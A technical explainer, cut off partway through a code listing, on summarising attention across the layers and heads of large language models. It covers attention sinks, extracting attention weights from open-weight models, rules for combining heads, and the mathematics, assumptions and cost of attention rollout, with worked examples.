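# Summarising attention across the layers and heads of large language models: rollout, flow, head importance and head clustering

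## Attention heads, layers and the two questions a summary answers

A large language model predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks in which small units called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. For every text the model processes, each head produces a table with one row per position. The row gives the share that the position draws from each position it can reach. The tables are easy to extract and plot, and researchers have long used the plots as clues to how a model works. But even a model that is small by current standards has about a thousand heads, so methods for summarising attention reduce the tables to something a person can take in, either a score for each input token or a score and a description for each head.

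### What one head computes

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an embedding table assigns each token a vector of numbers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

A head holds three matrices of learned weights. Multiplying a position's vector by each of them gives a query, a key and a value. To score how much position *i* should draw on position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j* and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their total, which turns them into shares:

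$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here *M* is the causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions by adding minus infinity to their scores, so softmax gives them a weight of exactly 0. Each entry of *A* is an attention weight, the share of attention between 0 and 1 that one position gives to another in this head, and each position's weights sum to 1. The full matrix is the head's attention pattern on this text. A transformer that predicts the next token under such a mask is called a decoder.

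Suppose a head with two-dimensional values processes a text of three tokens, and the third position's scores for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors are (0.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), the weighted sum is about (0.56, 0.33). Token 1 has the largest weight, but most of the result comes from token 2 because token 1's value vector is short.

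Another matrix, the output projection, converts the head's result back to the full width of the model. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual division of a head into two parts. The query and key matrices (together, the QK matrix) determine where the head attends, which is all that an attention pattern shows. The value matrix and the output projection (together, the OV matrix) determine what the head writes.

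### From heads to layers

A layer runs many heads side by side on the same input and adds their outputs to the vector already present at each position. A second block, the MLP or feed-forward block, then transforms each position separately, with no exchange between positions, and adds its own result. The running sum at a position is the residual stream: the token's embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written there. Sun and colleagues write both kinds of block in one line,

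$$H_{i+1} = H_i + \mathcal{F}_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)),$$

where RMSNorm, the normalisation step, rescales each position's vector to a standard length before the block reads it. After the last layer, a final normalisation and a matrix multiplication turn the vector at each position into scores for every possible next token.

Attention is the only way information moves between positions, but the vector at each position also depends on the residual connection, which carries the old content forward unchanged, and on the MLP blocks, which transform it in ways that don't appear in any attention pattern.

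### How many heads there are

LLaMA-2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, has 32 layers of 32 heads each. On a text of 1,000 tokens, each head's pattern holds 500,500 weights that the mask does not force to zero, so the whole model produces more than 512 million. Larger models produce many more, as the table shows. The figures for Llama 3.1 come from *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025). *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives those for Mistral Large, taken from the model's official configuration. For the two models from 2026, the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from its own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Google's Gemma 4 31B come from *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), a paper on serving the model efficiently.

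| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 32 | 1,920 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 128 | 7,808 |
| Mistral Large (2407) | 88 | 96 | 8,448 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 96 | 9,216 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 |

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so nobody outside the company can extract its attention patterns. The same is true of any model that a company offers only as a service. Outside researchers therefore study attention in open-weight models.

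These totals count query heads. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values (grouped-query attention). Heads in the same group are still distinct. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that each head has its own part of the output projection, so two heads can read the same values and write different things.

Not every head now has a full attention pattern, either. In Gemma 4 31B, 50 of the 60 layers attend only within a window of 1,024 tokens. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro compress the stored keys and values by a factor of 4, and each query attends to only 1,024 of the compressed entries, so an attention weight in those layers no longer corresponds to a single token. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, find that a growing number of models mix ordinary attention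 with other mechanisms. One of these, linear attention, compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state from which they can't be retrieved individually. The summaries that follow assume ordinary softmax attention over tokens, so applying them to a mixed model takes extra work.

### The token question and the head question

People summarise attention to answer one of two questions. The token question is which input tokens influenced a particular output, and by how much. The answer is a score for each token, and it applies only to that text. The head question is which of the model's heads matter, and for what. The answer is a score for each head, perhaps with a description of what the head does, and it should hold across many texts.

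One head's attention map is not enough to answer either question. For the token question, the problem is that attention mixes information across positions. In the first layer, the vector at position 3 mostly represents token 3. By layer 20, nineteen layers of attention have added information from earlier positions. If a head in layer 20 gives position 3 a weight of 0.9, that weight applies to whatever the residual stream at position 3 now contains, which may have come mostly from token 1.

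In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how well attention weights match each token's effect on a prediction. They trained a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For each layer, they compared the attention averaged over heads with the drop in the correct answer's probability when each token was blanked out in turn. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third, and it recovered only to 0.29 in the last. Results varied between sentences, with standard deviations of up to 0.5, and the model was an encoder, which has no causal mask. Still, the sharp fall after the first layer is hard to attribute to chance. It led them to propose attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices to trace weights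 back to the input.

For the head question, an attention map doesn't show what the head outputs or whether any later layer uses it. The map can also mislead if it covers only one kind of text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces an example that Guo and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 7B, where a head has varied attention patterns on computer code but puts nearly all its attention on the first token on Wikipedia text. Maps made from Wikipedia text alone would make this head look idle.

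### Attention, gradients and interventions

Attention weights are one kind of evidence about what a model relies on. Reading them takes a single pass through the model and doesn't alter its computation.

Gradient attribution scores a token or head by the derivative of the output with respect to it, which is how fast the prediction would change if that input changed by a tiny amount. Barbero and colleagues use a version of this to measure mixing, taking the size of the derivative of one position's final vector with respect to another token's embedding. They prove that, up to a constant, this derivative cannot exceed a sum over all paths through the layers, where each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an allowance for the residual connection. Because this is only an upper bound, heavy attention along a path permits a large influence but does not prove one.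 The derivation also ignores how changing a token changes the attention weights themselves.

Intervention attribution changes or removes a token or head and measures the effect on the output. Abnar and Zuidema intervened on tokens by blanking them out. Barbero and colleagues intervened more gently in Gemma 7B, swapping "greatest" for "best" and tracking how the change spread through the layers. The standard intervention on heads is ablation, which replaces a head's output with zero, an average, or its value on another text. Zheng and colleagues use "ablation" only for outright removal and call substituting other values "activation patching".

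Gradients and interventions can give different results for the same token. Suppose a model's probability for "yes" is a logistic function of one quantity, and a single token raises that quantity from 0 to 7. The probability is then 0.999 and the curve is nearly flat, so the derivative is about 0.001, but removing the token lowers the probability to 0.5. An intervention can also give the model an input unlike anything in its training, and some of the measured change may be a response to that unfamiliar input. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the output depends on. Both methods are still probably more faithful than raw attention, because they measure how the output changes.

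Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that the weights in text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradient scores, and that very different weights could yield nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that choosing alternative weights separately for each input does not yield a model that training would produce. Abnar and Zuidema hold that equating attention with explanation is wrong, but that attention can still support plausible interpretations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is a reason not to dismiss attention entirely, but it does not establish that any particular attention pattern is faithful. Deep transformers also mix information between layers, which adds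 a difficulty that classifiers with a single attention layer do not have.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention regardless of the text's content. It is usually the first token, and often a special marker for the beginning of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if positions give the first token an average weight above 0.3. They find sinks in 92% of the heads in LLaMA-2 7B and 93% in the version tuned for chat. Replacing natural text with random tokens lowers the figure only to 90%, so sinks depend little on meaning. The share of heads with a sink also depends on the threshold. Barbero and colleagues use 0.8 and find sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

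The main cause is softmax, which makes each row sum to 1, so a head cannot switch off by giving every token zero weight. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker, whose value vector is the shortest, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Token 1 in the worked example above has the same role.

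Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve some tasks. One such task requires a model to output the average of the preceding tokens at one trigger position and zero everywhere else. If a single softmax layer spread its weight over ordinary tokens at the other positions, it could output zero there only by shrinking those tokens' value vectors to almost nothing, and then it could not report their average at the trigger. Any such layer that solves the task must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. With several layers, the proof guarantees only a sink in at least one layer at some position. Ran-Milo also shows that the task has a solution with no sink when softmax is replaced with a function whose weights need not sum to 1. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that sinks did not form in trained language models of up to 1 billion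 parameters with unnormalised sigmoid attention.

The causal mask helps explain why the first token becomes the attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) notes that every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself. Its vector is therefore the same whatever follows. Sun and colleagues find that one or two early blocks write extreme values into a few entries of the sink token's vector, and that normalisation then turns it into a nearly constant input for the layers above. This gives the heads in those layers a stable key to attend to.

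Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that models need them to limit excessive mixing. Small models that they trained on longer texts developed more sinks, and in Gemma 7B, swapping a word disturbed other positions much more when the beginning marker was removed. Sun and colleagues report that they could suppress sinks without harming language modelling. Both findings make sense if models need some way to keep a head's output small, and a sink is just the way available in plain softmax attention. Some newer designs add a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason to hold a sink, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). In models without such a gate, sinks greatly distort attention summaries. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical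 prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the beginning marker, so a plain average over that model's heads mostly measures the sink.

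## Extracting attention from a large decoder and combining heads

Software that runs large models normally doesn't keep the attention weights. To save time and memory, it uses fused kernels, which are GPU routines that compute attention block by block and return only each head's output. FlashAttention is the best-known example. The outputs match the standard formula up to rounding, but the kernel never stores the full matrix *A*. To get the weights, a user must switch to a slower implementation that builds the matrix, or save the queries and keys and recompute it.

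### Getting the weights out

Most researchers run open-weight models through Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, which calls its slower implementation "eager". According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the guide for version 5.12 of the library, the default is PyTorch's built-in fused attention. A user can choose eager when loading the model or switch to it later:

```python
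model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
pattern = out.attentions[layer][0, head]
```

The last line gives one head's attention pattern for the first text in the batch. If the user doesn't request attentions, the field that would hold them is `None`.

Two research tools give the library a more uniform interface. From version 3 onwards, TransformerLens wraps the Hugging Face model and stores layer 0's attention patterns under the name `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a lighter wrapper that also needs eager attention. It reads the attention weights from a variable inside the library's code, so a library release that renames the variable can break it.

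When nnterp loads a model, it checks that each position's weights sum to 1, but this can't detect a missing causal mask, because softmax weights sum to 1 with or without one. Transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* fixed a masking bug of this kind in Llama and in several models that had copied its code, including Gemma and OLMo. Hugging Face also warns that a custom attention function can silently lose the mask if the user doesn't register a mask function with it. It is therefore worth checking that every weight on a later position is 0 and that the first token's weight on itself is 1.

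Recomputing the attention weights lets the model run at full speed. The user saves each layer's queries and keys, then applies the softmax formula to the heads of interest. For LLaMA-2 7B on 2,048 tokens, the saved vectors take about 1.1 GB in 16-bit numbers. The hooks described in TransformerLens' documentation of its *attention module* read queries and keys as they leave their projection matrices. Most current models then rotate these vectors to encode position, and some also normalise them, so the user has to repeat those steps. Comparing the result with eager attention on a short text shows whether any step is missing.

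### How much memory the weights take

On 2,048 tokens in 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the attention patterns of LLaMA-2 7B's 1,024 heads need

$$1{,}024 \times 2{,}048^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.6 \text{ GB}.$$

The model's own parameters take about 13.5 GB. The library also stores the zeros from the causal mask, which make up nearly half of the attention weights. Doubling the text to 4,096 tokens quadruples the total size of the attention weights to 34 GB, and Llama 3.1 405B would need 135 GB to store them for 2,048 tokens.

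Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, measured the memory used by attention rollout on Llama 3.1 8B. When the model summarised news articles, peak GPU memory averaged 16.1 GB without attribution and 42.6 GB with rollout. This is an increase of about 165%, not the 62% listed in the paper. The rollout average also excludes failed runs, some of which ran out of memory on the 80 GB card, so it probably understates the memory needed for long texts.

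Much of this memory use is avoidable. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that the library collects the attention weights of every layer as the model runs. A user can instead attach to each layer a function that averages the weights across heads, saves the average and discards the rest. For LLaMA-2 7B on 2,048 tokens, one layer's weights take 268 MB, and the 32 averaged matrices take another 268 MB.

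The saving is far larger if only the last position is needed, because its rows across all 1,024 heads take about 4 MB. These rows are enough for direct attention, the weights that the position making the prediction gives to each token. They can show, for instance, whether any head at that position attends to the answer in a document. Obtaining them during generation also takes little computation, because the model stores earlier keys and computes one new query per token.

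Rollout follows information through intermediate positions, so it needs the full attention matrix from every layer below the top one. In the top layer, the last row is enough. For example, if the last position in layer 2 gives most of its weight to position 5, rollout needs position 5's row in layer 1 to find where that content came from. Attention flow also needs the full matrices.

### What newer attention layers change

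Only some of the cheaper attention layers in recent models leave an ordinary matrix to extract.

| Layer type | Example | What the user can extract |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | Llama 3.1 8B: 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values | A full matrix for each query head |
| Sliding-window | Gemma 4 31B: 50 of 60 layers | A matrix with zeros outside the window |
| Latent | DeepSeek-V3: all layers | A full matrix for each head |
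| Sparse | DeepSeek-V3.2: up to 2,048 selected tokens per query | Weights on the selected tokens, zero elsewhere |
| Compressed sparse | Some layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weights on compressed entries, not tokens |
| Linear | Qwen3-Next: 36 of 48 layers | No softmax attention matrix |

Grouped-query attention matters mainly when the user recomputes attention weights, because several query heads share each stored key. Latent attention stores one compressed vector per token, from which each head derives its own key and value. The user needs to expand that vector before computing any weights, but the result is an ordinary attention pattern.

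Sliding windows distort averages over layers. In Gemma 4 31B, a token 5,000 positions back gets a weight of exactly 0 in 50 of the 60 layers, so its average weight could be at most 0.17, even if the other 10 layers attended only to it. Nearby tokens have no such limit, so it makes sense to report windowed and full layers separately. Hugging Face's *gpt oss* documents the configuration field `layer_types`, which gives each layer's type.

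With sparse attention, a token's weight may be zero only because a separate selection step left it out, so the head never scored it. Compression is a bigger obstacle, because summarising attention by token requires a rule for dividing each compressed entry's weight among its tokens. An equal split is the obvious choice, but it is an assumption about the model.

Linear attention has no softmax, but for the simplest versions a coefficient can still be calculated for each pair of tokens. These coefficients can be negative and needn't sum to 1, so they are not attention weights and can't be interpreted as shares, as they usually are in rollout. In Qwen3-Next, a summary built only from ordinary attention would leave out three quarters of the layers that move information between positions.

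OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which acts as an attention sink without using a token. The weights on real tokens therefore sum to less than 1. A user can record the missing share separately or rescale the row to sum to 1, but rescaling makes an almost inactive head look fully active. In 2025, Dumas still listed access to attention weights in gpt-oss as work in progress.

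### Combining the heads of a layer

Token summaries usually merge the heads of each layer into one matrix. The most common rule, which Abnar and Zuidema also used, is the mean. Two alternatives are the maximum, taken separately for each pair of positions, and a weighted mean in which more important heads count for more:

$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad A^{\max}_{ij} = \max_h A^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad A^{w}_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

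Here *H* is the number of heads, and the importance weights *w* are non-negative and sum to 1.

Suppose a model reads "Marie Curie and Marie" and predicts "Curie". Head A specialises in repetition, so it attends to the word that followed the earlier "Marie". Head B spreads its attention broadly and contributes little to the prediction. The table shows the attention weights from the last position. In the weighted mean, head A has a weight of 0.8 and head B has a weight of 0.2.

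| | Marie | Curie | and | Marie (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Head B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Weighted mean | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The mean ranks the last "Marie" first, which hides the head that attended to the answer. The problem grows with the number of heads. If one head in a layer of 32 gave "Curie" an attention weight of 0.60 and the others gave it zero, the mean would be 0.019.

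Taking the maximum across heads puts "Curie" first, but the resulting row sums to 1.60. Rollout needs rows that sum to 1, so the user would have to divide the row by 1.60, which lowers "Curie" to 0.375. The maximum also keeps the peak of every head, including heads whose output is close to zero, and an attention sink in a single head is enough to give the first token a high score.

Lan and colleagues compared ways of combining heads in their MACS score, which takes the maximum over heads. On 350 reading-comprehension questions, they measured how well the score ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage, using the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). The maximum scored 0.601, the mean 0.570 and the minimum 0.443. This is weak evidence for preferring the maximum, because its margin over the mean is about the size of the 95% confidence interval they give for the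 full method (±0.03). The answers were also short spans of text, which should suit a rule that favours high values.

A weighted mean avoids both problems if the importance weights are right. Evidence from Meta's OPT models suggests that these weights should depend on the text. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) show three heads from one layer. Two attend heavily to particular words, while the third spreads its attention almost evenly. They report that leaving out heads like the third doesn't affect the prediction. In a larger test, they ran each input once to find the heads with the largest outputs, then again with only those heads and a similar selection of MLP neurons. They could leave out up to 80% of the heads on average with similar results, but different inputs needed different heads. Importance weights estimated on one set of prompts could therefore give little weight to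 a head that another prompt depends on.

### Attention sinks and template tokens

Instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, use a template that wraps each message in special tokens marking the speaker and the start and end of the turn. These tokens and the beginning-of-sequence marker can together take most of the attention. For example, after averaging over heads, the last position might give 0.80 of its attention to the beginning-of-sequence marker, 0.10 to the template tokens, and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to the three words of a question.

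If the special tokens receive 0.90 of the attention and three words receive 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, keeping every token preserves the model's actual weights, but the words look equally unimportant on a heat map scaled from 0 to 1. Dropping the special tokens and renormalising gives the words 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This makes their order clear, but the result would be the same if they had received a hundredth as much attention. The safest choice is to report the special tokens' total of 0.90 alongside the renormalised weights.

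The order of averaging and renormalising also matters. Suppose one head puts 0.99 on the sink and 0.01 on word X, while another puts 0.10 on the sink and 0.90 on word Y. Renormalising each head before averaging gives X and Y 0.50 each. Averaging first gives X 0.01 and Y 0.99. Averaging first is usually better because it doesn't magnify heads that put nearly all their weight on a sink.

Dropping the first token loses little information about the text, because its vector doesn't depend on what follows. But template tokens after the user's message can attend to the message, so later positions may receive its content through them. Rollout should therefore keep these tokens in the matrices during multiplication, or the summary will lose every route that passes through them. They can still be separated in the final scores.

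Software settings can change the sink as well. According to the documentation of its *bridge module*, TransformerLens by default adds a beginning marker to text input, even for models trained without one. If a chat template has already added a marker, the prompt may have two. Printing the tokens before extracting attention will show whether this has happened.

Lan and colleagues rank only the tokens of the passage, excluding special tokens and instructions. This suits testing whether a method finds answers, but it can't show how well the method handles attention sinks.

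### One prompt or many

Averaging a token summary over many prompts makes sense only if the tokens at each position correspond, as they do when every prompt follows the same template and only a name changes. Otherwise, position 7 might be a verb in one text and a comma in the next. The average then preserves patterns that depend on position alone, mainly the sink and a preference for recent tokens, but spreads attention that follows meaning across many positions. If a head always gives 0.9 of its attention to a repeated name, but the name is at position 3 in half the prompts and position 7 in the rest, the average is 0.45 at each.

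One remedy is to group tokens by role before averaging, for example into names, punctuation and template tokens. The weights still depend on prompt length, since attention spread evenly gives each token 0.1 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.001 in one of 1,000. Measuring each weight relative to that even share makes texts of different lengths more comparable.

Studying heads requires many prompts of different kinds. For example, the LLaMA-2 7B head that looks idle on Wikipedia text does not look idle on code. The spread across prompts matters as much as the mean, because a head that attends to the sink on 95% of prompts and to a specific token on the other 5% has an average pattern much like that of a head that is always idle. The same problem arises when measuring distances between heads to cluster them.

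## Computing attention rollout

Attention rollout takes one attention matrix per layer, usually the average over heads, and combines them into a single matrix with a row for each position and a column for each input token. Each row estimates what share of a position's final vector came from each token. Only the last row matters for predicting the next token, because the model makes that prediction from the last position.

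### The residual step and the product

Abnar and Zuidema start from what an attention block does to the residual stream. Let $V_\ell$ hold the residual stream after layer $\ell$, one row per position, and let $W_\ell$ be that layer's averaged attention matrix. (Here $V$ does not mean a head's value vectors.) They write the block as

$$V_\ell = V_{\ell-1} + W_\ell V_{\ell-1} = (W_\ell + I)\,V_{\ell-1}.$$

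The identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the residual connection. The rows of $W_\ell$ and of $I$ each sum to 1, so the rows of $W_\ell + I$ sum to 2. Halving them turns the entries back into shares:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I.$$

Rollout multiplies these matrices recursively, from the first layer up to the last layer $d$:

$$R_1 = \hat{A}_1, \qquad R_\ell = \hat{A}_\ell R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_d = \hat{A}_d \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1.$$

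The first layer is on the right because it acts on the input first.

### A worked example

Take three tokens and two layers with a causal mask. In layer 1, adding the residual connection gives

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.15 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

and in layer 2

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.125 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

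Each row of the rollout is a weighted average of the rows of $\hat{A}_1$, with weights from the matching row of $\hat{A}_2$:

- Row 1: 1 × (1, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0)
- Row 2: 0.3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.7 × (0.25, 0.75, 0) = (0.475, 0.525, 0)
- Row 3: 0.25 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.125 × (0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.625 × (0.1, 0.15, 0.75) = (0.344, 0.188, 0.469)

Without the residual term, the last row of $W_2 W_1$ is

0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.25 × (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.25 × (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) = (0.675, 0.200, 0.125).

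Position 3 draws most on its own token when the rollout includes the residual connection, but it draws most on token 1, by a wide margin, when the connection is left out.

### Rollout as a sum over paths

A path starts at a position in the top layer and steps down to one position per layer until it reaches an input token. Its weight is the product of the weights along the way, and a token's rollout score is the sum over all paths that end at it. Six paths lead down from position 3 in the example:

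| Path | Layer 2 weight | Layer 1 weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 1 → token 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 → 2 → token 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.03125 |
| 3 → 3 → token 1 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
| 3 → 2 → token 2 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.09375 |
| 3 → 3 → token 2 | 0.625 | 0.15 | 0.09375 |
| 3 → 3 → token 3 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.46875 |

The three paths to token 1 add up to 0.34375, which rounds to the 0.344 above.

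Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, sort the same total by the number of layers in which information passes through attention instead of the residual connection. For two layers, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$R_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(I + W_1 + W_2 + W_2 W_1\right).$$

A model with $d$ layers has $2^d$ such terms, all with equal weight. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that rollout is equivalent to the average result of tossing a coin at every layer to decide whether to apply the attention matrix or the identity matrix. With a fair coin and 32 layers, 95% of the weight goes to terms with between 11 and 21 attention steps, and about a millionth goes to terms with three or fewer.

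That may be a poor allocation. Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier to identify which text had produced an attention map, then tested it on maps from a language model not used in training. With Qwen2-1.5B as the unseen model, the classifier was right 27.9% of the time on full rollouts and 76.5% of the time on the terms with exactly three attention steps. The low-order terms evidently contain more text-specific information, though this doesn't show that they are more faithful to the model's predictions.

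The repeated averaging also makes the rows more alike. The Dobrushin coefficient is half the summed absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows, so it is 0 when all rows are identical. In the example it falls from 0.90 after layer 1 to 0.66 after layer 2. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) found that it also fell with depth in transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. When the coefficient is small, rollout gives every position nearly the same token scores. In a decoder the first row is always (1, 0, 0, …), so if the rows converge, their weight must converge on the first token.

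### What rollout assumes

Rollout assumes that token identities mix linearly. If the vector at position 2 is 25% token 1 and 75% token 2, rollout assumes that any head attending to position 2 receives the two tokens in that proportion, but a real head can be selective about what it reads. According to *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024), two heads applied in succession with fixed patterns act like one head, whose pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Rollout multiplies the patterns but leaves out the OV matrices. For example, if a lower head at position 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 and an upper head gives position 2 a weight of 0.9, the product is 0.72. But if the upper head's OV matrix maps the directions in which the lower head writes to zero, nothing from token 1 gets through by this route.

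The two halves in $\hat{A}_\ell$ give attention and the residual connection equal weight. This follows from writing the attention output as $WV$, which assumes that heads copy vectors at full size. The real output may be much shorter or longer than the vector it is added to. A more general form is $(1-\lambda)I + \lambda W$, where the mixing weight $\lambda$ is attention's share. In the example, token 1 overtakes token 3 once $\lambda$ passes about 0.58, so the ranking depends on $\lambda$, which Abnar and Zuidema fixed at one half without measuring it. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead estimate $\lambda$ for each layer from the sizes of the residual stream and the attention output.

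Each head in a layer has its own value and output matrices, so averaging the heads' attention patterns would be exact only if every head had the same OV matrix (Rola, 2026, *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*). For decoders that process video, *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) instead uses a weighted mean that favours heads attending strongly to the visual tokens.

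Rollout leaves value vectors, normalisation and MLP blocks out of the calculation. Liang and colleagues argue that normalisation and the MLP blocks can be omitted because neither moves information between tokens. That is a good reason to ignore them when tracing which paths information can take, but not when measuring how much each path carries. An MLP block could cancel what attention has just brought to a position, and rollout would still count it. Biccari and colleagues accordingly use rollout to study how attention spreads information, and do not call it a faithful attribution. In their age-prediction models, rollout agreed with a gradient-based score on some of the top-ranked variables but only weakly over the full ranking.

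Finally, rollout gives the same result whichever output a user wants to explain. After "The capital of France is", each token's score is the same whether the user asks why the model favours "Paris" or why it gives some probability to "Lyon". The implementation in PyHealth, a library for machine learning on health data, accepts a target class only for compatibility with other methods and then ignores it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) therefore tests rollout only against the class that the model predicted. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises many methods for explaining image models because they too return the same picture whatever class the user asks about.

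### Rollout for a single head

Head 5 in layer 1 has no special connection to head 5 in layer 2, because all heads read from and write to the same residual stream. Multiplying the attention patterns of head 5 across all layers would therefore trace a path that doesn't exist in the model. Abnar and Zuidema attribute the mixing of heads to the feed-forward block, but summing the head outputs already mixes them.

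Their solution is to keep heads separate only in the layer of interest and to merge them in all the layers below. For head $k$ in layer $\ell$, this gives

$$R_{\ell,k} = W_{\ell,k}\, R_{\ell-1}.$$

Suppose layer 2 of the example has two heads, whose attention weights from position 3 are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). Their mean is the (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) used above. Multiplying each by $\hat{A}_1$ gives (0.918, 0.045, 0.038) and (0.258, 0.405, 0.338). The first head draws almost entirely on token 1. The second head's share for token 1 is 0.258, higher than its attention weight of 0.1, because positions 2 and 3 had already taken in some of token 1 in layer 1.

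This version is meant to show what one head reads, so it leaves out the residual connection in the top layer. Including it would add the same term, half of what position 3 already held, to both heads and make them look more alike.

### What it costs

Abnar and Zuidema's recursion computes every row of the rollout. At each layer it multiplies two full matrices, which takes $n^3$ multiplications by the standard method, so the whole rollout takes order $d \cdot n^3$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. They state it as order $d \cdot n^2$, which is right for one row. In the example, the last row comes from multiplying (0, 0, 1) by $\hat{A}_2$, which gives (0.25, 0.125, 0.625), and then multiplying that by $\hat{A}_1$, which gives (0.344, 0.188, 0.469). Each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, which takes $n^2$ multiplications. For 32 layers and 2,048 tokens, one row takes about 134 million multiplications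 and all the rows take about 275 billion.

The calculation that takes less compute needs more memory. It runs from the top layer down, while the model runs from the bottom up, so the user has to keep every layer's averaged matrix. To compute the full product, the user can multiply each layer's matrix into a running product as the model runs, then discard that matrix. For 2,048 tokens, the running product takes only 17 MB in 32-bit numbers.

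### Code and checks

Both calculations are short in PyTorch. The input `W` is a list of averaged attention matrices in 32-bit numbers, starting with the first layer.

```python
def rollout(W):
    I = torch.eye(W[0].shape[0])
    R = I
    for W_l in W:
        R = (0.5 * W_l + 0.5 * I) @ R
    return R

def rollout_row(W, i):
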